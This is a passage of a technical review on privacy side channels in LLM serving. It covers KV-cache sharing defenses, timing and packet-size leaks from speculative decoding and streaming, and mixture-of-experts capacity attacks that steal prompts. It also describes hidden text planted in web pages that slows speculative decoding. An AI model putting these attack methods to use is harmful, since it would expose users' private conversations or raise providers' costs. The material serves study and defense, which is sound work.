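Here *a*<sub>1</sub> is the share of sensitive entries that the rules miss, *a*<sub>2</sub> is the share of those that the small model also misses, and *a*<sub>3</sub> is the share of the remainder that the main model misses. In the paper's tests, the rules were correct about 38% of the time and the small model about 97%. If the same error rates applied to sensitive entries, about 1.9% of them (62% × 3%) would get past both. The main model cannot catch all of these because it never receives the entries that the small model confidently misclassifies. On longer prompts whose sensitivity depended on context, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50%.

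Pennas and colleagues tested SafeKV independently. Its code was not public, so they built their own version from the published description. This version left 3.05% of prompts unprotected, including statements such as "I work in the only bakery in the city" and "I pick up insulin weekly". The small model was also much slower, averaging about two seconds per check, compared with about 0.12 seconds in the original tests, partly because it shared a processor with the main model. Some entries left the cache before they had passed the checks. SafeKV performed much better when the small model had its own processor.

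SafeKV follows the prefix rule, so one private word near the start of a prompt prevents other users from reusing anything after it. *CachePrune* avoids this by removing the sensitive tokens and sharing the remaining pieces wherever they appear in a prompt. In a collection of search questions with retrieved passages, an automatic detector marked only 0.2% of the text as sensitive, which leaves a lot to share.

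A cached piece's keys and values are not exactly right for a different prompt, because they depend on the text that originally came before the piece. CachePrune estimates this dependence from attention scores, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token. The piece can be reused only if the scores between its own tokens add up to more than the scores from those tokens to earlier text. Even then, the server recomputes the keys and values for the 25% of the piece's tokens that depend most on earlier text.

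The *CachePrune* experiments assumed an attacker with unlimited guesses who learns only whether each guess hit the cache. The cache never shares tokens marked as sensitive, so the attacker recovered none of them from the cache. The attacker could still use the surrounding text to infer 2.2% of them exactly and the meaning of 6.4%. *CachePrune* does not protect sensitive tokens that the detector misses.

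CachePrune reduced the time to first token from 797 to 273 milliseconds for questions about scientific papers and from 1,554 to 342 milliseconds for meeting transcripts. Those figures overstate its advantage over separate caches, because the baseline server reused nothing, even between requests from the same user. Answers became slightly worse on two of the three datasets, including the scientific papers, where a score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.30 to 0.28.

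### Reacting to suspicious reuse

CacheSolidarity relies on who created each cache entry and who reuses it, so it does not need to recognize private text. When someone reuses entries that another user created, the system flags the last entry the two prompts share. After that, users can reuse entries beyond the flagged one only if they created those entries themselves.

Suppose Ana and Ben send the same medical form with different names. Ben's request reuses the cached form up to the name, so the system flags the point where the shared text ends. If Carla then sends the form with a guess at Ana's name, her request reuses the cached form, but the server recomputes the name whether or not her guess is right.

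Pennas and colleagues prove that this hides other users' data even from an attacker who can see exactly which entries hit, with two exceptions. A secret in the first entry is unprotected because there is no earlier entry to flag. The system also cannot stop an attacker who is the first to reuse someone's text and guesses the secret correctly on that attempt.

The estimate of how often these exceptions occur comes from four collections of prompts, in which between 0.01% and 1.35% of prompts had a secret in the first entry. The language model BERT guessed the secret on the first attempt in 1.5% to 5.0% of cases. BERT is small and old, so a current model would probably do better. Overall, CacheSolidarity protected 96.12% of prompts, about as many as the rebuilt SafeKV.

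CacheSolidarity reused up to 70% more cached text than separate caches did and reduced delay by up to 30%. Its average performance was within 5% to 10% of full sharing, and its checks added 0.007 milliseconds per request.

The system can also turn its protection off when cache hits and misses take similar amounts of time, as they often do on a busy server. The administrator sets how much the two sets of times must overlap first, and Pennas and colleagues recommend 80% to 100% for sensitive applications. Turning the protection off is risky even at that threshold, because the overlap does not measure the delays of other requests, which Sun and Xiao used to detect hits.

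### Delaying answers

An operator can delay fast responses to hide the time saved by cache hits, instead of restricting what users share. Random delays are a weak way to do this because an attacker who can repeat a measurement can average out the noise. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the noise's standard deviation from 100 milliseconds to 10 milliseconds.

A more reliable delay makes hits about as slow as the slowest misses, but users then lose most of the benefit of caching, which according to Chu and colleagues can cut the time to first token by up to 73%. In tests by Yan and Zhang, delaying every request for sensitive text raised the median from 149 to 417 milliseconds. The server still avoids the repeated computation, so it can handle as many requests as before.

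Their system, Mirage, delays answers only when someone appears to be guessing. For each user and each sensitive opening, such as a patient's record, it keeps a score:

new score = old score × 0.995<sup>seconds since last request</sup> + 1

Mirage adds 1 to the score only if the text after the opening is new, and it delays answers when the score exceeds 1. A user's first request brings the score to 1 and gets a fast answer. A different request a moment later raises it to almost 2, and the score then takes about 138 seconds to fall back to 1. An honest user, such as a doctor who quickly asks two different questions about the same record, would also trigger the delay.

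Once triggered, Mirage's delay applies to both cache hits and misses. Mirage holds back the first token until about the time by which 97% of recent misses would have started, plus a margin. It delays every later token by the same amount, because otherwise the tokens produced in the meantime would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. When several answers are ready at once, Mirage also shuffles their order.

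Cache hits also affect the timing of later tokens, so those tokens can reveal a hit too. Without a defense, a classifier that saw only the gaps between tokens distinguished hits from misses with an AUC of 0.90 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Mirage reduced this to 0.53, close to chance. The highest AUC with Mirage was 0.63 across similar tests on two models, including tests that used the whole stream.

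Yan and Zhang also repeated earlier attacks on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Mirage reduced the success rate of Song and colleagues' attack from 92.4% to 0.2%, and of Zheng and colleagues' attack from 59.4% to 0.4%. Separate caches were about as effective, with success rates of at most 0.5%. In the test with 64 tenants near full capacity, Mirage's time to first token was 611 milliseconds, compared with 542 for full sharing and 1,858 for separate caches.

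Mirage comes with a mathematical bound on what delayed answers can reveal. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the delays of hits and misses, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Each delayed answer reveals at most *d* bits. If each fast answer reveals at most one bit, an attacker who wants to identify a secret with near certainty needs at least this many requests:

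*N* + (*H* − *N*) / *d*

Here *N* is the number of fast answers before the delay starts, and *H* is the uncertainty about the secret in bits. For 500 equally likely medical conditions, *H* is log<sub>2</sub> 500, or about 9. With one fast answer and Yan and Zhang's estimate of 0.06 for *d*, the minimum is about 134 requests. Without a defense, *d* can be as high as 1, which lowers the minimum to 9.

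The value of *d* has to come from measurements, not from the proof. The estimate of 0.06 comes from a classifier with an AUC of 0.53, using the formula 2 × AUC − 1. On a larger model, a classifier that examined individual streams reached an AUC of 0.58. The same formula then gives 0.16, which lowers the minimum to about 51 requests. A better classifier could lower it further.

The bound also covers only the timing of the attacker's own answers. Delaying an answer does not hide a cache hit if the provider reports the number of cached tokens with each answer. Sun and Xiao measured the effect of a hit on other requests, which the delay does not hide either.

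Yan and Zhang adapted Mirage to semantic caches by counting how many different subjects appear in a burst of similar questions. With ten possible topics, where random guessing would succeed 10% of the time, attackers identified the topic another user had asked about in 96% to 99% of trials without the defense and in 4% to 13% with it.

### Several accounts and slow guessing

Having several accounts does not help an attacker if every account has its own cache. It does not help against CacheSolidarity either, because the first reuse by any of the accounts flags the entry for the others.

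SafeKV is harder to assess because Chu and colleagues describe its fallback rule in two conflicting ways. The rule divides the number of different users who hit a cache entry by the total number of hits, and makes the entry private again if this ratio looks suspicious. The design section treats a high ratio as suspicious if almost nobody had used the entry before, while the security analysis treats a persistently low ratio as suspicious. Checking for a low ratio would catch one account that sends many guesses, but might miss the same guesses spread over many accounts.

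Mirage keeps a separate score for each authenticated user and one shared score for all anonymous requests, so each extra authenticated account gives an attacker another fast guess. A single score shared by everyone would prevent this, but in Yan and Zhang's test it delayed 93% of legitimate requests, which then took 87 milliseconds instead of 25. Separate scores eliminated these delays, though only in a simulation.

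An attacker could also wait for the score to fall between guesses. In Yan and Zhang's worst case, this succeeded 76.5% of the time. They consider that case unrealistic because it assumes the score returns to zero before every guess and the victim's text never leaves the cache. Their argument is weaker for services that keep cached text for a long time. An operator can prevent this attack by delaying even the first request, but then everyone who uses sensitive text waits longer. For applications that need absolute security, Pennas and colleagues consider full separation the only reliable option.

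## What do speculative decoding and streaming reveal to someone watching the connection?

Researchers have used the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets to tell medical conversations from programming ones, to pick out a question from a known list of 50, and to guess some of an answer's wording. Speculative decoding makes this easier because predictable text arrives in larger bursts, but streaming leaks information even without it. Several providers have started padding their packets, which makes such inferences harder but not impossible.

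### Guessing ahead without changing the answer

Because memory limits the speed of decode, the main model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to produce one, and speculative decoding uses this spare capacity. In the form that Leviathan and colleagues introduced, each round has four steps:

1. A cheap method, often a much smaller model, proposes *k* tokens in a row.
2. The main model processes all of them in one pass and calculates its own probabilities at each position.
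3. The engine goes through the proposals in order and accepts each with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). Here *p* is the main model's probability for the token and *q* is the cheap method's.
4. At the first rejection, the engine discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement token from a corrected distribution. If it accepts all *k* proposals, the same pass supplies one extra token.

The corrected distribution is max(0, *p* − *q*), scaled so that the probabilities add to 1. It contains only tokens that the draft method proposes too rarely.

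Suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no". The main model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and the faster drafting method gives it 80%. The engine accepts a proposed "yes" with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so it outputs the proposed "yes" in 80% × 75% = 60% of cases. It always accepts a proposed "no", which happens in 20% of cases. In the remaining 20%, it rejects "yes" and replaces it with "no", the only alternative. The user therefore gets "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, the same as with the main model alone.

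The same holds for any token and any cheap method:

P(token) = min(*p*, *q*) + (*p* − min(*p*, *q*)) = *p*

If the main model gives a token probability *p* and the draft model gives it *q*, the token arrives as an accepted proposal with probability min(*p*, *q*) and as a replacement with probability *p* − min(*p*, *q*). These add up to *p*, so the output keeps the main model's distribution. Some variants give up this guarantee. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) notes that Medusa and Hydra, when they sample at random, accept any token to which the main model assigns a high enough probability, which changes the distribution.

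The speed depends on how often the guesses are right. Let *a* be the chance that the engine accepts each guess. A round always produces one token. It produces a second with probability *a*, a third with probability *a*<sup>2</sup>, and so on, so the expected number of tokens per check is:

1 + *a* + *a*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sup>*k*</sup> = (1 − *a*<sup>*k*+1</sup>) / (1 − *a*)

With four guesses, the formula gives 3.36 tokens when *a* is 0.8 and 1.94 when *a* is 0.5. It assumes that every guess has the same independent chance of success. That is only roughly true of real text, but the speeds Leviathan and colleagues measured mostly matched their predictions. With random sampling, their smallest proposal model had an acceptance rate of 0.62 on translations and 0.53 on news summaries.

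If each round takes 30 milliseconds, 100 tokens arrive in about 0.9 seconds at an acceptance rate of 0.8 and about 1.5 seconds at 0.5. Predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, therefore arrives faster and in larger bursts than less predictable text.

### What timing reveals through encryption

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each message, so packet sizes still reveal roughly how much data was sent. If a service sends all the tokens from a round together, a round with four correct guesses produces a larger packet than a round with none. If it sends them separately, they arrive close together. A network observer can record both the packet sizes and their timing.

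Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, tested how much timing reveals to an observer who can record traffic but not change it. The observer first queried the same system to learn the typical timing of its answers, then tried to tell whether a simulated conversation was about medical advice or coding. On open-source systems that used speculative decoding or similar techniques, accuracy after ten messages was between 89.5% and 99.8%, depending on the technique, compared with 50% for guessing.

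Commercial models showed similar variations in speed. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests equally fast, whereas the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy ones twice as fast as hard ones. Carlini and Nasr could not tell which technique OpenAI had introduced, but they could use the difference without knowing.

On the ChatGPT website, the researchers distinguished medical from programming questions from a single answer, with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. They also identified which of ten languages a story was written in 49% of the time for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-4o. These tests used packet sizes as well as timing, so speculative decoding may account for only part of the result.

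An observer may also have to keep relearning the patterns. Over a month, accuracy remained high for Claude 3 models, declined slowly for GPT-4 and suddenly fell to chance for GPT-3.5. Carlini and Nasr suspect that OpenAI changed how it served GPT-3.5.

An attacker who can both add text to a user's requests and time the answers can learn more. Carlini and Nasr used this method on open-source models to infer a secret number in the prompt, though with some errors. The attack requires far more control than watching a network.

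### Recognizing a question from packet sizes

Packet sizes give a steadier signal than timing because network and server load do not affect them the way they affect timing. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag et al., 2024) studies an observer trying to identify which of 50 medical questions someone has asked a chatbot. The observer knows all 50 questions and has recorded the packet sizes of several answers to each.

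The table shows how often the observer correctly identified the question under four forms of speculative decoding. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are.

| Method | Where the proposed tokens come from | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of existing text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
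| LADE | Word sequences the main model generated earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The main model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

A higher temperature makes answers to the same question vary more, so they are harder to recognize. REST is an exception because its pattern of correct guesses barely changes between those answers.

The EAGLE results come from the most realistic test, in which the vLLM server was more than 1,500 miles from the user. Timing alone identified only 14.4% of the questions at the lower temperature, and 6.4% when Wei and colleagues simulated a heavily loaded server. These low rates don't contradict the high accuracy that Carlini and Nasr report, because choosing between two topics is much easier than choosing among 50 questions.

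Packet sizes also reflect word lengths, so speculative decoding is only one source of the signal. It is still a large one, since Wei and colleagues report an accuracy above 50% even after padding hid the lengths of individual tokens.

The results depend heavily on the observer knowing the exact questions. When users reworded them, accuracy was at most 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST in the main tests. In another test, the observer had no access to the real questions and prepared with a list of 50 common diseases. The observer named a disease with similar symptoms in 23% to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing.

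Wei and colleagues also found that an ordinary user can extract stored data without watching anyone's connection. REST takes its proposals from a store that may contain a company's documents or earlier conversations. A user who can tell which tokens arrived together can identify accepted proposals, and so learns some of the store's contents. In a test with a public collection of 120,000 conversations, a user extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours. Wei and colleagues recommend that operators fill such stores only with public data and remove personal details.

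### Reconstructing an answer from word lengths

Streaming leaks information even when the model produces one token at a time. If a service sends each token as soon as it is ready, the packet sizes reveal how many characters each token has. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct answers from these lengths.

The lengths alone leave many possibilities. Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 English nouns with four letters and 905 with five, so a sentence missing one of each could be completed in almost 800,000 ways. To narrow these down, they trained a language model on answers from GPT-4, which often uses stock phrases, especially at the start of an answer. A model trained on general text did much worse, inferring the topic of an answer's opening in only about 5% of cases.

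Trained on GPT-4's answers, the method inferred the topic of the opening segment (roughly a sentence) in 54.5% of 10,000 test cases and closely reconstructed the segment in 28.9%. For whole answers, these figures fell to 38.0% and 5.5%, and only 0.27% of the reconstructions were correct in every character. The paper's abstract presents its opening-segment results as if they applied to whole responses, which greatly overstates how much of a conversation an observer could read.

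Even the figures for topics are generous, because Weiss and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if its measured similarity in meaning to the original exceeded 0.5. One success was a sentence about alcohol harming sleep patterns, although the original was about liver function, and an observer would not know which details were wrong.

These tests used exact token lengths. On captured traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the attack correctly inferred the topic of the opening segment 17.7% to 53.0% of the time, depending on the service. The rate was lowest for OpenAI's developer API, which sent tokens in pairs. Of the 16 services that Weiss and colleagues examined, 11 leaked token lengths, three possibly did, and Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot did not.

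### Finding a rare topic

An observer can find conversations about a chosen topic without reconstructing any text. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this on 28 models from major providers. Their target topic was whether money laundering is legal. They sent each model 100 wordings of this question many times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on wordings of the target question that had been left out of training.

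McDonald and Bar Or score the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100% is perfect. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. For most models, packet sizes were much more informative than timing.

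As when an attacker tests many texts against a cache, most alarms can be false despite a high score if the topic is rare in real traffic. If *r* is the recall, *f* is the share of other conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, and *N* is the number of other conversations for each one about the topic, then:

precision = *r* / (*r* + *f* × *N*)

Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the target conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If both kinds are equally common, about 99% of its alarms are correct. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each target, it raises about 111 false alarms for every correct one, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

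McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio of 10,000 to 1. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% if the observer needed to find only 5% to 20% of the target conversations. If the observer needed to find 50%, precision remained at 100% for eight models and was at most 10.5% for the others. Finding even 5% could seriously harm people in a country that punishes discussion of a topic, and an observer can wait for the same person to raise it again.

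However, the test was too small to establish a precision of 100% at that ratio. If a classifier raises no false alarms in *n* conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been used as test data, the true rate could be as high as one in about 3,900 conversations. At a recall of 20% and a ratio of 10,000 to 1, precision could then be as low as 7%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise interpreting these projections cautiously.

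The experiment also covered only one topic and used only single questions. Real traffic is more varied, which could make the topic harder to detect, while longer conversations could make it easier. In a further test on GPT-4o, more training data consistently improved the classifiers.

### Hiding sizes and times

A provider can hide the signal by changing the size, number or timing of packets. The table gives results for the main options. Wei and colleagues measured how often an observer identified one of 50 questions, while McDonald and Bar Or used their precision-recall score, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

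| Defense | Who tested it | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | Accuracy falls to 2%, the same as guessing | 230 times as much text data |
| Add up to 48 random bytes | Wei and colleagues | Falls from 100% to 27% for REST and close to guessing for LADE and BiLD | 5 to 8 times as much text data |
| Add random text | McDonald and Bar Or | Score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | More data |
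| Group the tokens from 20 rounds | Wei and colleagues | Falls from 100% to 52% for REST and from 65% to 9.2% for LADE | Text appears in jumps |
| Group five tokens | McDonald and Bar Or | Score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Insert fake packets | McDonald and Bar Or | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | 2 to 3 times as much traffic |

Total traffic would grow by a factor much smaller than 230, because that figure counts only the text itself, which is a few bytes per token. Services already send much more data than that with each token. In the traffic that Carlini and Nasr recorded from Claude 3, each token came with about 150 bytes of formatting.

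McDonald and Bar Or's figures in the table are for GPT-4o mini, which benefited less from the defenses than most models. In their simulations, grouping at least five tokens removed most of the risk for most models. But some services that already grouped tokens still leaked a lot. Alibaba's Qwen models sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack's projected precision against them was 100% at 20% recall.

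Grouping tokens can also fail if it hides only one of the two signals. Because Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens in one packet, Carlini and Nasr could at first tell two requests to Claude 3 Opus apart with only 60% accuracy. Their accuracy rose to 100% when they also used packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each packet contained.

Sending messages at fixed intervals removes the timing signal. The server sends an empty message when no token is ready and holds back extra tokens when several are ready. Carlini and Nasr estimate that sending a message every 10 milliseconds would cause almost no delay but increase traffic by 50% to 300%. At one message every 80 milliseconds, traffic would grow by less than 10%, and each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later. The messages would also need to be the same size, or their sizes would still reveal token lengths.

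Even equal packets at equal intervals reveal roughly how long the answer is, unless the server also adds padding at the end. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which the number of tokens alone was enough to identify the target language of a translation. Sending the whole answer at once hides the pattern of individual tokens and gives the server time to check the text first, but without padding it still reveals the approximate length, and it makes users wait.

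Providers have mostly chosen random padding, which adds little overhead and keeps streaming fast. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes how the company responded when Weiss and colleagues contacted it. According to McDonald and Bar Or, Cloudflare added a string of random length to each streamed token, and OpenAI and Microsoft later adopted similar padding. They report that OpenAI and xAI fixed the Whisper Leak problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. As of November 2025, some other providers had declined to act and several had not responded.

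McDonald and Bar Or collected their main results before these fixes. They think random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods, although a score of 92.9% shows that a good deal of information remains, which better classifiers could use.

### Inputs that slow the service

Because speculative decoding depends on correct guesses, someone can also raise a provider's costs. Jones and colleagues showed that text hidden in a document or web page can make the main model reject more of the proposed tokens. They tested seven forms of speculative decoding on math problems, programming tasks and news summaries, using Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model.

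When the model always chose the most likely token, the more effective attack reduced the average speedup by 12.2% on programming, 18.0% on math and 36.8% on summaries. In the worst case, the model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. With random sampling, some attacks made speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. One method's speed on summaries fell from 2.78 times that of ordinary decoding to 0.96 times.

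The attack can cancel the speedup from speculative decoding and add a small overhead, but it cannot slow a service much further. It also tends to make answers noticeably worse. On summaries, a score for overlap with a reference text fell by almost half. When Jones and colleagues tried to preserve answer quality on math problems, most of the slowdown disappeared.

An attacker also has to know which main model the service uses, because text designed for one size of Vicuna usually had much less effect on another. Services built on well-known open models are therefore the most likely targets. Jones and colleagues processed only one request at a time, so they did not measure whether the wasted checks would also slow other users' requests in the same batch.

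## Can requests processed in the same batch affect or expose one another?

Other requests in a batch can change a request's answer by using up the limited capacity of a mixture-of-experts model's experts, or by changing how the server rounds its sums. In 2024, researchers used limited expert capacity to alter another user's answer and to recover short secret messages, but only in modified models and with unrealistic control over the batch. Rounding affects ordinary services, but it does not expose one user's text to another. Someone with access to the hardware or its records can learn more, because the experts that a model selects can reveal most of the words in a text.

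Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, express the ideal as an equation, which in simplified form is:

*F*(*x*, *B*) = *F*(*x*, *B*′)

Here *F* is the answer, *x* is the request with its settings, and *B* and *B*′ are any two states of the rest of the server, such as quiet and busy. A system that meets this condition is batch-invariant.

### When an expert runs out of room

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores the experts for each token and usually sends the token to those with the highest scores. If many tokens prefer the same expert, that expert has too much work while others sit idle. Some designs therefore give each expert a capacity, the largest number of tokens it can take from one batch:

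capacity = *k* × *C* × *T* / *n*, rounded to a whole number

Each token uses *k* of the *n* experts, and the batch contains *T* tokens. The designer chooses *C*, which sets how much spare room the experts have. At *C* = 1, they have just enough room if the tokens spread evenly.

Suppose a batch has six tokens, three from Ana followed by three from Ben. The model has two experts, each token uses one of them, and *C* is 4/3, so each expert has room for 1 × 4/3 × 6/2 = 4 tokens.

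| Place in batch | Token | Preferred expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's first | A | A processes it |
| 2 | Ana's second | A | A processes it |
| 3 | Ana's third | A | A processes it |
| 4 | Ben's first | A | A processes it and is now full |
| 5 | Ben's second | A | A skips it |
| 6 | Ben's third | B | B processes it |

If the router had sent Ana's third token to expert B, expert A would have had room for Ben's second token. Ana's text has therefore changed how the model processes Ben's. The skipped token stays in Ben's prompt but continues to the next layer without expert A's output, which can change Ben's answer. Some designs instead send the token to another expert that still has room.

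### Two attacks from 2024

In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed that an attacker could use this effect to cause a wrong answer. They tested Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so they had to add one for the attack to work. The batch contained eight prompts of 12 tokens each, or 96 tokens. With *C* set to 1.6, each expert could take 38 tokens (2 × 1.6 × 96 / 8, rounded down).

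In a test by Hayes and colleagues, the victim's prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1. The attacker wrote the other seven prompts in the batch, always placed the victim's prompt last and could see the model's probabilities for the next token. An automated search found attacker prompts that filled one expert, so that it skipped a token from the victim's prompt. The model's most likely answer then changed from "2" to "1". This answer was fairly easy to change, because the model had originally given "2" a probability of only 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The same attacker prompts changed the answer to only one of two similar sums.

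The attack failed when each expert had room for at least half of the batch's tokens. It also failed when the victim's prompt came first, because this router fills the experts in batch order. If each token uses several experts, even the first prompt can still be affected, because the router assigns every token's first choice before any token's second choice. Shuffling the batch stopped the attack in tests, but only removing each expert's token limit, or raising it to the size of the whole batch, guarantees that tokens cannot displace each other.

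A second study, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), used experts' limited capacity to read a victim's message. It examined expert-choice routing, in which each expert selects the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. If an attacker correctly guesses a hidden token and the text before it, the guess and the hidden token get the same score. When the expert has room for only one of them, their order in the batch decides which one it processes. This dependence on order can reveal that the guess was right.

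Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, needing up to about 100 requests per token on average. The messages were single common English words, which the model processed letter by letter, so each guess had only 27 possible values. The researchers used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its router with an expert-choice one and rounded some internal numbers to produce exact ties. They also assumed that the attacker:

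- had a full copy of the model
- could choose the position of every prompt in the batch
- could put the victim's message in the same batch as their own prompts again and again

The attack takes far more work with realistic prompts. The maximum number of requests grows with the vocabulary size times the square of the message length, so going from a five-letter word to a 100-token prompt with Mixtral's 32,000-token vocabulary multiplies that maximum by almost 500,000. The attacker also has to use their own copy of the model to work out which experts processed a token. Two layers of eight experts allow 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, combinations, and each further layer multiplies this number by 256. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems at present, though they expect that better methods could make it more efficient.

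### Do current models share expert capacity?

Several widely used open models appear not to have this weakness. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu et al., 2025) explains that DeepSeek's router picks the highest-scoring experts separately for each token. This differs from expert-choice routing, where tokens compete for places.

A capacity limit could still make tokens compete under DeepSeek's design, but there is indirect evidence that there is no such limit. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode in which answers do not depend on batch size or request order. vLLM's developers have verified this mode on mixture-of-experts models including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, two versions of Qwen3, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. This would be difficult to achieve if one user's tokens could push another's out of an expert.

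That evidence covers only these models as vLLM runs them, and another engine could add a capacity limit to save memory or computation. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many mixture-of-experts models used routing that depended on batch order. Developers of closed models rarely disclose such details, so outsiders cannot tell whether requests to those models share expert capacity.

### Why the size of a batch changes an answer

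Even a model without experts can give different answers to the same request, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Processors keep more digits, but the order of addition affects their results in the same way.

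*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that these differences usually don't come from parallel cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, though people often blame this. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gave identical results, and a server that receives exactly the same batch twice will normally produce the same answers.

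The order changes because the server divides its work differently when the batch size changes. With a large batch, it can keep every core busy by giving each one complete sums. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the server splits a long sum among several cores and adds their partial results. Users cannot control how busy the server is, so the differences look random to them. Reusing cached text can also change how the server groups these sums.

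Such a tiny difference usually has no visible effect, but it can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely. Every later token then depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely token. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

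These differences can affect more than wording. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server, the answers to 33 of 1,319 math problems (2.5%) changed. This does not mean that other users' words had entered those answers. The differences mainly make a service harder to check, because if an auditor reruns a recorded request and gets a different answer, the cause could be a different load, a changed model or a false record.

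### The price of repeatable answers

Batch-invariant computation makes the server add numbers in the same order regardless of load. For example, the server can always divide 1,000 cached tokens into three groups of 256 and one of 232, instead of basing the number of groups on how many cores are free. With this method, Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers about Feynman were all identical.

The server becomes slower because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, producing 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds with a better attention program. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into optimizing these programs.

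Requests that need repeatable answers can also slow down other requests in the same batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower programs, and tokens produced per second fell by 56%.

More recent methods avoid much of this slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) relies on a weaker property called position invariance, which means that a request gets the same result regardless of its neighbors or its place in the batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. The server can therefore use fast programs if it pads batches to a fixed shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape. Xin and colleagues instead keep the programs that are already batch-invariant and stop the server from switching between them as the load changes.

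| Method | Test | Cost compared with normal serving |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | *BlockLock*, batches of four | More than twice the delay |
| Fixed batch shape | *BlockLock*, batches of four | 5.4% to 6.9% more delay |
| Repeatable modes in vLLM and SGLang | Xin and colleagues, four H100 processors | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token |
| Fixed choice of programs | Xin and colleagues, four H100 processors | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token |

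The *BlockLock* figures come from much smaller batches than a large service uses, so they may not predict the overhead there. Xin and colleagues' system had its lowest overhead only when it was tuned to each level of load. With settings for a different type of traffic, it could take 4.17 times as long. vLLM's own mode is still in beta, and operators have to turn it on.

These fixes may not stop requests from affecting one another through limited expert capacity. Xin and colleagues assume that, apart from rounding, each answer depends only on its own request. That assumption is false if another user's tokens can fill an expert, and adding numbers in a fixed order does not remove this dependence on other requests.

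### What expert selections reveal

Expert routing also creates a privacy risk even when tokens do not compete for room, because the choice of experts depends on the text. Someone who obtains a record of those choices may be able to reconstruct the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers with 32 experts each. Every token uses four experts per layer, so each layer can select any of 35,960 groups of four.

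Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes about 18 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the selections for a token contain at most 206 bits of information across all layers. Much of this information reflects the surrounding text, and layers partly repeat each other, but the upper limit is far above the 18 bits needed to identify the token.

A decoder trained on 100 million tokens of web text learned to reconstruct text from the model's expert selections. On new 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that considered each token's selections separately recovered 63.1%, so the surrounding selections helped considerably. Adding errors to the recorded selections reduced the accuracy but did not eliminate the leak.

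These results are for an attacker who already has accurate records from all 24 layers and can collect training data from the same kind of model. Ordinary customers do not receive such records, but a company that runs part of a model for someone else, or an employee who can read internal logs, might have them. Nuriyev and Kulp did not systematically test longer passages or whether a decoder trained on one model works on another.

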